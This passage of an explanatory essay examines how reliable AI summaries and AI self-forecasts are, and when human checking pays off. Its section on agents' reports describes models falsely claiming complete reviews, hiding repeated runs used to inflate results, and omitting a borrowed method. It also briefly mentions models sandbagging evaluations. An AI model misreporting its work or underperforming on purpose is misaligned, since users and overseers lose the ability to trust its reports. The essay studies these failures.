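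How much checking such signals would save depends on how many errors a reader is willing to miss. *Gaokerena* (2026) reports how well a probe detected hallucinations in individual claims from the answers of two small Persian medical models. For one model, the probe caught 58% of hallucinated claims, and 45% of its flags were right, which implies that a reader would have to check about 27% of all claims. For the other, it caught 81%, but only 30% of its flags were right, and the reader would have to check about 48%. Both results are much better than checking the same number of claims at random, but neither has been repeated on summaries.

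## Can a model predict whether it will succeed at a task?

Someone who delegates a whole task to a model, such as fixing a fault in a program, needs to know how likely the model is to succeed, but the model's own forecast is a poor guide. In tests of models released up to early 2026, every model overestimated its success rate before starting, and most were only somewhat more confident about the tasks they completed than about the ones they failed. Tests of newer models show that, after finishing a task, they often misreport what they did.

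### Forecasts before a task

For *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very serious mistake. The models then attempted the tasks in a separate step.

All the models were overconfident, but most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Claude models were a partial exception. The more capable ones were steadily less overconfident and seemed better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC, a measure of this ability, than several Llama and GPT models.

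The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for this test. Otherwise a model could have solved the problem in its reasoning before giving its estimate, as some of Moran and Whiting's models did. The results therefore cover only estimates made without first reasoning through the task.

### Accepting or refusing work

In a second experiment, the models acted as contractors. The researchers offered each model nine programming tasks in turn, paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. After each task it accepted, the model was told whether it had succeeded. On average, the model could solve half the tasks it was offered.

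If a model accepts a share *a* of the tasks it can solve and a share *b* of those it can't, then

expected profit per offer = 0.5a − 0.5b.

A model with perfect judgement earns 50 cents per offer, and one that accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the others earns 20 cents. A model so overconfident that it accepts every task earns nothing, however well it ranks the tasks by its likelihood of success.

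Some models therefore earned more just by refusing more tasks. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half the tasks, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made roughly zero profit. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learnt to be more selective, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. After eight rounds of feedback, every model's average confidence was still above 50%, even though they had been prompted to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

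Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the decisions made sense given the estimates. Each model nearly always accepted tasks above some confidence threshold and declined those below it. Someone who cared only about average profit would set the threshold at 50%, but the models set it higher, which suggests that they were averse to risk. To measure this, let *u*(*w*) be the value a model places on having *w* dollars. At the threshold *t*, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

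t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model with no winnings has a threshold of 80%. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then 0.8 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4. Losing a dollar lowers this model's utility four times as much as gaining one raises it. The researchers concluded that the models made roughly rational decisions but overestimated their chances of success.

A high threshold might instead compensate for inflated estimates. If all of a model's estimates are 30 points too high, a threshold of 80% produces the same decisions as a threshold of 50% would with accurate estimates. The models' choices don't show whether this or loss aversion explains the high threshold. The models also wrote each estimate immediately before the decision, in the same reply, which probably made the two more consistent.

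The choice of tasks limits what this experiment can show about self-knowledge. The researchers used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, so a model could have done well just by recognising which tasks are hard for models in general.

### Does confidence improve along the way?

A model might judge its chances better once it has started work. Barkan and colleagues tested this with agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools to read files and run code. Ten OpenAI and Claude models tried to fix reported bugs in real software projects, taking up to 70 steps on each of 499 tasks. After every step, the researchers asked the model to estimate its chance of eventual success.

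All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and slowly on tasks they would fail, so the gap widened and then closed. Several recovered some of their sensitivity when the researchers asked them to reflect on their finished solutions. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models were no better than the others, although they were better in Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test.

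Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the opposite trend on 100 harder software tasks. They had a second copy of the model watch the agent's progress and estimate its chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the task to 17% three-quarters of the way through, while the true success rate was 27%. An observer looking for signs of confusion may notice more problems than the agent doing the work.

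These doubts gave almost no warning of failure. Claude's confidence fell slightly further on successful attempts (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points), so stopping the agent whenever its confidence dropped sharply would have cancelled good work at least as often as bad. Gemini 3 Pro did better, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work progressed.

### Reviewing the finished work

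Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates before the agent started and after it had finished. The estimating copy could read the project's files but could not run any code. In another test, they told it to look for bugs in the finished solution before giving its estimate. The table shows average estimates, some calculated from the published overconfidence figures.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | After looking for bugs |
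|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The paper's headline comparison is Gemini's 77% against a true rate of 22%, but its forecast before starting was even worse.

Seeing the solution did not help the models to tell success from failure. AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 before the work and from 0.51 to 0.58 afterwards. With only 100 tasks, the differences could easily be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. For a task involving a browser's dark mode, one estimator gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent would need the exact name of a setting. After seeing the code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

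Looking for bugs can expose this kind of mistake. In another failed attempt, the agent had to make a library website return an extra identifier. An ordinary review found the one-line change sensible and gave it an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting review found that a later part of the program would drop the identifier, and gave the change a 25% chance.

On average, the instruction reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. A model could achieve this by finding real faults and lowering its estimates for bad solutions, or by lowering its estimates for all solutions. GPT-5.2 Codex seems to have done the latter, since its estimates fell by 11 points for successful solutions and 12 for failed ones. Subtracting about 12 points from its ordinary estimates would give the same benefit. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for successes and 18 for failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests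 that these models did find real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant. The bug hunt also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

Even when the three models agreed, they were usually wrong. Before the work started, all three made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. The overconfidence doesn't seem to come from models favouring their own work. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own solutions higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's higher.

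### Training an agent to predict failure

Prompting can only draw out information that a model already uses or could easily find. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried to improve the forecasts through training. The live version of the method works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At each step, it writes its next action and its confidence, *c*, that the attempt will eventually succeed.
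2. When an attempt ends, every step in it receives the same label, *Y*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Each step earns a reward of 1 − (c − Y)² for its confidence, in addition to the reward for completing the task.

This formula rewards honesty. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c².

The expected reward has a slope of 2(*p* − *c*) with respect to the stated confidence *c*, so it is highest when *c* equals the true probability of success *p*. An agent with a 30% chance of success would receive 0.79 on average if it stated 30% confidence, but only 0.43 if it stated 90%.

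Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on recorded attempts at household tasks, text adventures and online shopping, all simulated in text. The AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on the household tasks, from 0.58 to 0.72 on the adventures, and from 0.46 to 0.85 on shopping.

The trained agent could have made those gains just by becoming less confident at later steps, regardless of its progress. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a later step is more likely to belong to a failure. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained agent in two of the three environments. But some of the improvement was real, because when Hathidara statistically removed the influence of these two factors, the trained agent still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained one was close to chance.

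In live training on the household tasks, Hathidara used a stricter control and compared only the first three steps of each attempt, where the step number alone gave no useful information. The AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. But when the comparison was between successful and failed attempts at the same task, training brought no clear improvement. The agent had learnt which tasks it tended to fail, not which attempts were going badly. (On the text adventures, it did get better at distinguishing attempts in the first few steps.)

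Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between about 0.05 and 0.12 after training, but much of that drop came from the model learning that success was rare. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The early steps with the highest confidence are a better measure of practical value. Of the top 10%, 56% to 66% came from successful attempts, compared with 49% before training. The tests used simple games and an old model, so the method may work differently on the coding agents people now use.

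If a model's forecasts mostly reflect which tasks are hard, a record of past results might predict success about as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a breakdown by type of work, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. If a manager had equal numbers of these two kinds of task and used those rates as the predictions for each task, the AUROC would be 0.77, higher than any of the three models achieved in Kaddour and colleagues' tests. It would be lower for a more typical mix of work, because the success rates for these two kinds of task are unusually far apart.

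Better forecasting would also have risks. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack is more dangerous if it can predict which actions would fail and expose it. A model hiding its abilities by aiming for a particular low score would also need to predict which questions it could answer. Overconfidence would make it miss the target, probably by enough for testers to notice.

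### What agents report about their own work

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report for the user. The report summarises the record of what the agent did, so it can be unfaithful in the same ways as any other summary. The agent doesn't need to predict anything to write it, because the record is already in its context.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as checking mathematical proofs or auditing the security of a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's context, and the researchers prompted the agents to explain what their reviews had covered. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

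In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. A judge model compared each report with the list of opened files. It classified 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews as misleading, because they claimed that the review was complete or didn't mention the unopened files. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete reviews: falsely claimed to be complete | Incomplete reviews: gap not mentioned |
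|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% |

Gemini refused three of the five jobs, so its figures come from only 40 runs. An agent may have good reasons to search selectively rather than open every file, so falsely claiming a complete review is a clearer failure than not mentioning the unopened files. Agents that made this false claim also missed faults that the researchers had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

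Research reports can mislead more subtly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a new training method. They compared the results with a recent method invented by people, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for the extra time Sol's method took. Fable's method brought no improvement.

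Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its final write-up, Fable mentioned the repeats only briefly and only for some measurements, while Sol didn't mention them at all. Both models also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods contributed little or drew heavily on earlier work.

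Owen and Bye say these accounts of the methods "weren't directly untrue". Most of the deception lay in what the accounts left out, which claim-by-claim checks tend to miss. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, made the same kind of omission. It had probably seen the human invention during training. It built its method from a partial copy of that invention and searched the project's code for the invention's name, but never mentioned the invention when describing its work. A reader could have discovered this only by examining the agent's working records.

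## When can a summary be used without checking it?

Readers can reasonably use a summary unchecked when the chance of a serious error, multiplied by the harm it would do, doesn't justify the effort of checking. By this rule, most shoppers can rely on a summary of reviews of a cheap product, but a police force should check a summary of body-camera footage. The rule is hard to apply because readers seldom know how likely an error is, and a check may not find it.

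### The checking rule

Let p be the chance that a summary contains a serious error, C the cost of relying on that error, and k the cost of a check. Suppose for now that a check always finds the error. Someone who checks pays k. Someone who doesn't check pays C if the summary is wrong and nothing if it is right, or pC on average. Checking is therefore cheaper when

pC > k, or equivalently p > k/C.

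A serious error here is one that would change what the reader does, so p, unlike a hallucination rate, includes serious omissions and excludes harmless hallucinations.

Suppose an office has 1,000 summaries, 100 of which each contain a serious error that would cost $200. Checking a summary costs $10, so the threshold for checking is a 10/200, or 5%, chance of a serious error. The table shows the cost of several policies.

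| Policy | Checks | Missed errors | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check none | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Check all | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Check 200 flagged summaries containing 80 of the errors | $2,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Check 200 flagged summaries containing 40 of the errors | $2,000 | $12,000 | $14,000 |
| Follow a model that reports a 2% risk for every summary | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

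The first set of flags saves money because it divides the summaries into a group with an error rate above the 5% threshold and a group below it. Of the flagged summaries, 40% contain a serious error, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The second set is also much better than chance, with serious errors in 20% of the flagged summaries and 7.5% of the others. But 7.5% is still above the threshold, so the office should check the unflagged summaries too. That brings the cost back to $10,000, the same as without flags.

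The model that assigns a 2% risk to every summary puts them all below the threshold, so the office checks none. Overconfidence like this is plausible, given how much models overestimate their success at other tasks. If the office corrected the 2% to the true 10%, it would check everything and pay $10,000. To reduce the cost to $6,000, it needs risk scores that are higher for bad summaries than for good ones.

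### Can readers sense which summaries are wrong?

A reader with no risk score has to judge a summary's accuracy from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge answers to questions this way. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. People read each answer with the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had assigned to their own answers, which users don't normally see.

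The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling which answers were right. A long, detailed summary might have the same effect, though the study didn't test summaries.

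We can estimate how much the office would save by using each signal instead of checking every summary for $10,000. We assume that the risk scores of good and bad summaries follow normal curves with the same spread, and that the office checks every summary with a risk above 5%. A signal with an AUROC of 0.59, like the readers' impressions, would save less than $20. The best self-checking method on BBC articles (0.66) would save about $350, and a signal as good as GPT-3.5's internal probabilities (0.75) would save about $1,450. Saving $4,000, as in the table, would require a far better signal than any of these.

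Steyvers and colleagues also found that people paid attention when a model expressed doubt. In a second experiment, explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

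However, this did not help people choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most of them lacked the knowledge to correct the model. They agreed with it 82% of the time, and when they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Someone reading a summary is in a better position, because they can check the source when they see a warning.

### When the check misses the error

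So far, every check has succeeded. Now let q be the share of serious errors that a check finds. A check saves qpC on average, so it is worthwhile only if

p > k/(qC).

If the office's checkers find only half the errors, the threshold doubles to 10%. Checking all 1,000 summaries costs $10,000 and leaves 50 errors that cost another $10,000, for a total of $20,000, the same as checking none. Checking only the 200 summaries marked by the better flags brings the total down to $14,000. Choosing the right summaries to check therefore matters more when the checks are unreliable.

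The value of q depends heavily on what the checker compares the summary with. A busy person may rely on their memory of a meeting or incident, and a misleading summary can change that memory. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied the errors in AI summaries of video and their effect on people who had seen the events.

Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* describes a test in which researchers had ChatGPT and Gemini summarise two 25-second animated videos of a red car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The prompt asked for a factual account of at least 300 words that included everything important. All 20 summaries contained errors, and 19 left out the collision. On average, they omitted 51.6% of the details the researchers considered central. Gemini made a critical mistake in every summary and ChatGPT in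 30% of its summaries, but ChatGPT invented details more often, in 70% of its summaries compared with 50% of Gemini's.

These results come from only two very short animations. The models also had to interpret moving images, so the error rates are weak evidence of how accurately they summarise text.

In the memory experiment, people watched a video of a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. A day or two later, they read a summary written with ChatGPT, which named either the correct sign or the wrong one, which the researchers had substituted. They then had to identify the sign from their memory of the video. Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* reports that, among the 328 people analysed, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

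An accurate summary may have reminded some people of a sign they had forgotten, so the misleading summary may not have caused all of that 39-percentage-point gap. Still, the people who read the misleading summary did slightly worse than the 50% expected from choosing between the two signs at random.

Telling people that AI had written the summary gave them no measurable protection. Participants who believed that a human transcriber had written it did about as well as those who knew it came from AI. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) also reports that people's trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference. Psychologists have known for decades that information people receive after an event can alter their memory of it, and this seems to be the same effect.

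If a checker can notice an error only when they still remember the detail correctly, then q would be at most about 0.45 for errors like this one. The office's threshold would rise to about 11%. Checking all 1,000 summaries from memory would cost about $21,000, more than checking none. (A real check from memory might be quicker and cheaper, but it would still miss over half the errors.)

This doesn't show that human checking fails in general, because the participants had to answer from memory. Somebody who watched the video again would have seen the sign. The experiment also tested a planted mistake about one detail, whereas the most serious fault in the real summaries was that they left out the collision. A witness would probably notice that omission, because being hit by a car is much harder to forget than a road sign.

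The effect has also been found with text. The Deccan Herald describes an experiment in which people read a story and then received misleading information about it from an AI summary or a chatbot. They formed false memories of the story, remembered fewer of its actual details, and were less confident about the ones they did remember.

### Low stakes: product reviews

*Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of American adults said they referred to AI summaries when searching online. Online shops also use AI to summarise customer reviews, and these summaries can mislead shoppers by changing the tone of the reviews without inventing any facts.

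In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) used a model to label each source and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 26.4% of cases. That figure is an average across models that were mostly small and are now old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The sources included electronics reviews and news interviews.

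Most of these changes were mild. An early version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* breaks them down for four models. For reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. A negative review received a positive summary in only 1.4% to 2.2% of cases, depending on the model.

Such reversals can greatly affect what people buy. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* had 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them, using examples chosen for their extreme changes of tone. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases, compared with 52.3% for the originals. The paper describes the summary readers as 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is about 31 percentage points, which makes them 60% more likely. Because the examples were extreme, the experiment shows how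 much a badly distorted summary can sway people and doesn't measure the effect of an average one.

Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reported that the AI "hallucinated 60% of the time when queried about the products". In the paper it covered, that figure is for questions about news events after the models' training. A reader would have had to check the paper to find this mistake, as with a mistake in an AI summary.

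The same rule applies to somebody buying a $40 headlamp. If there is a 2% chance that the summary has turned bad reviews into good ones, and a bad headlamp would be a complete waste of money, the expected loss is 80 cents. Few people would spend five minutes reading reviews to save that much, so it is reasonable to trust the summary. For a $2,000 camera, the same 2% risk makes the expected loss $40, so reading some reviews is worthwhile. Both figures would be lower if the buyer could return the product.

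Reading customer reviews seems to work well as a check on an AI summary. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. People read the product description, then an AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative, and asked people for their opinion of the product at each stage.

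Summaries moved opinions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when people saw them before the reviews, but only about 0.4 points when they saw them after. Reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. A misleading summary therefore did less damage if people went on to read the reviews. That was easy with only four reviews, but shoppers who face hundreds may never get past the summary, which shops usually display first.

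People also underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their opinion more than the reviews did in about 28%. Readers who think these summaries barely influence them may therefore be wrong, and the harm a mistake could do is a better basis for deciding whether to check.

The shop that publishes the summary has good reason to check it, even though no individual shopper does. If n people rely on the same summary, one check protects all of them, so the threshold for checking falls to k/(nC). With 10,000 potential buyers of the headlamp, an expected loss of 80 cents each adds up to $8,000, and the shop could prevent most of it with a few minutes' work.

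Shops may have little incentive to check summaries when errors increase sales. Quan and Shen found that AI summaries of TripAdvisor reviews for 905 hotels were more positive than the reviews themselves. Slides published by the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, raise the question of whether this result depends on how the researchers measured sentiment. The question is fair because, in early results from Alessa and colleagues, models toned down praise more often than they exaggerated it.

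### High stakes: police footage

*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that police forces increasingly use AI to write incident reports. A mistake in a report could affect whether prosecutors charge somebody or whether a court believes a witness. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in a quarter of cases, models failed to identify basic details such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun.

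Suppose it costs $50 to have someone watch the footage and check the summary, and a serious error would cost $20,000 in legal fees and compensation. The threshold is then 50/20,000, or 0.25%. Even if only one in 20 of these failures were serious, the rate of serious errors would be 1.25%, five times the threshold. These costs are invented, but their ratio would have to be off by more than a factor of five to change the answer.

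A police force might hope to show that a better model was safe enough to use unchecked. It could check a random sample of summaries and see whether any contained a serious error. If the true rate is t, the chance of finding no errors in n summaries is (1 − t)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold, the force needs a sample large enough that

(1 − t)ⁿ < 0.05

when t equals the threshold. For the office with a threshold of 5%, 59 summaries without a serious error would be enough. For the police force, it would take about 1,200. At $50 each, that would cost $60,000, and the force would have to start again whenever it changed to a new model. If the reviewers sometimes missed errors, it would need an even larger sample.

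Summaries in high-stakes work therefore usually need checking, even when models are very accurate. The lower the acceptable error rate, the more evidence it takes to show that a model meets it, and published hallucination rates for current models are far above 0.25%.

A checked summary can still contain serious errors. Suppose the serious error rate before checking is 1.25%, and the reviewer finds 90% of those errors. The remaining errors would cost an average of $25 per summary, on top of the $50 for the check. The summary is worth using only if it saves more than $75 compared with having an officer write the report, after allowing for the officer's own mistakes.

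In the San Francisco discharge summaries, GPT-4 Turbo made six of the most harmful errors and the doctors made five. That small difference matters when a hospital is deciding who should write the first draft, but the decision to check depends on each writer's own error rate. If six such errors in 100 summaries justify a check, five almost certainly do too, and the hospital should have somebody check its doctors' summaries as well.

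### What human checking can and can't do

The best argument for human checking is that a person can go back to the source and may catch mistakes that the model, or a similar one, would repeat. A person may also know things that no document contains, such as what happened in a meeting.

The European Union's AI Act relies on this kind of oversight for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to override its output and be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Clubic's *L'IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n'ont jamais existé* reports that the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for some high-risk uses, including policing and recruitment. It also argues that the memory experiment undermines this safeguard, because people who knew that AI had written the summary were still misled.

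This is a good objection to relying on awareness alone. But knowing that AI wrote a text is not the same as training in automation bias, and the experiment didn't test people who could override the summary after looking at the source. The objection would be stronger against a rule that let officers approve AI reports from memory. A sensible rule would require them to rewatch the footage, preferably before reading the summary.

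Reading the source first also makes omissions easier to notice. Someone who starts with the summary will check the claims it contains and may never think about what is missing. In the hospital discharge summaries, nearly all the most harmful errors were omissions. A doctor who first lists the diagnoses, medicines and follow-up appointments that should appear is more likely to notice when one is missing.

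Reading the whole source takes away much of the benefit of having a summary. One compromise is to apply the rule to individual claims. Suppose that checking a whole medical summary costs $10, but looking up one dose in the patient's record costs 50 cents. If a wrong dose would cost $200, the dose is worth looking up whenever the chance of an error is above 0.25%, even if the rest of the summary isn't worth checking. This works best when the reader already knows which facts matter most.

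Human checkers also make mistakes, even with the source in front of them. Chen and colleagues' trained annotators, who had no other task, were wrong nearly a quarter of the time when working alone. Somebody who checks summaries in the middle of other work may well do worse, especially if errors are rare. An employer can estimate q by planting a few known errors and counting how many the checkers find. Without an estimate, it can't tell whether its checks are worth what they cost.
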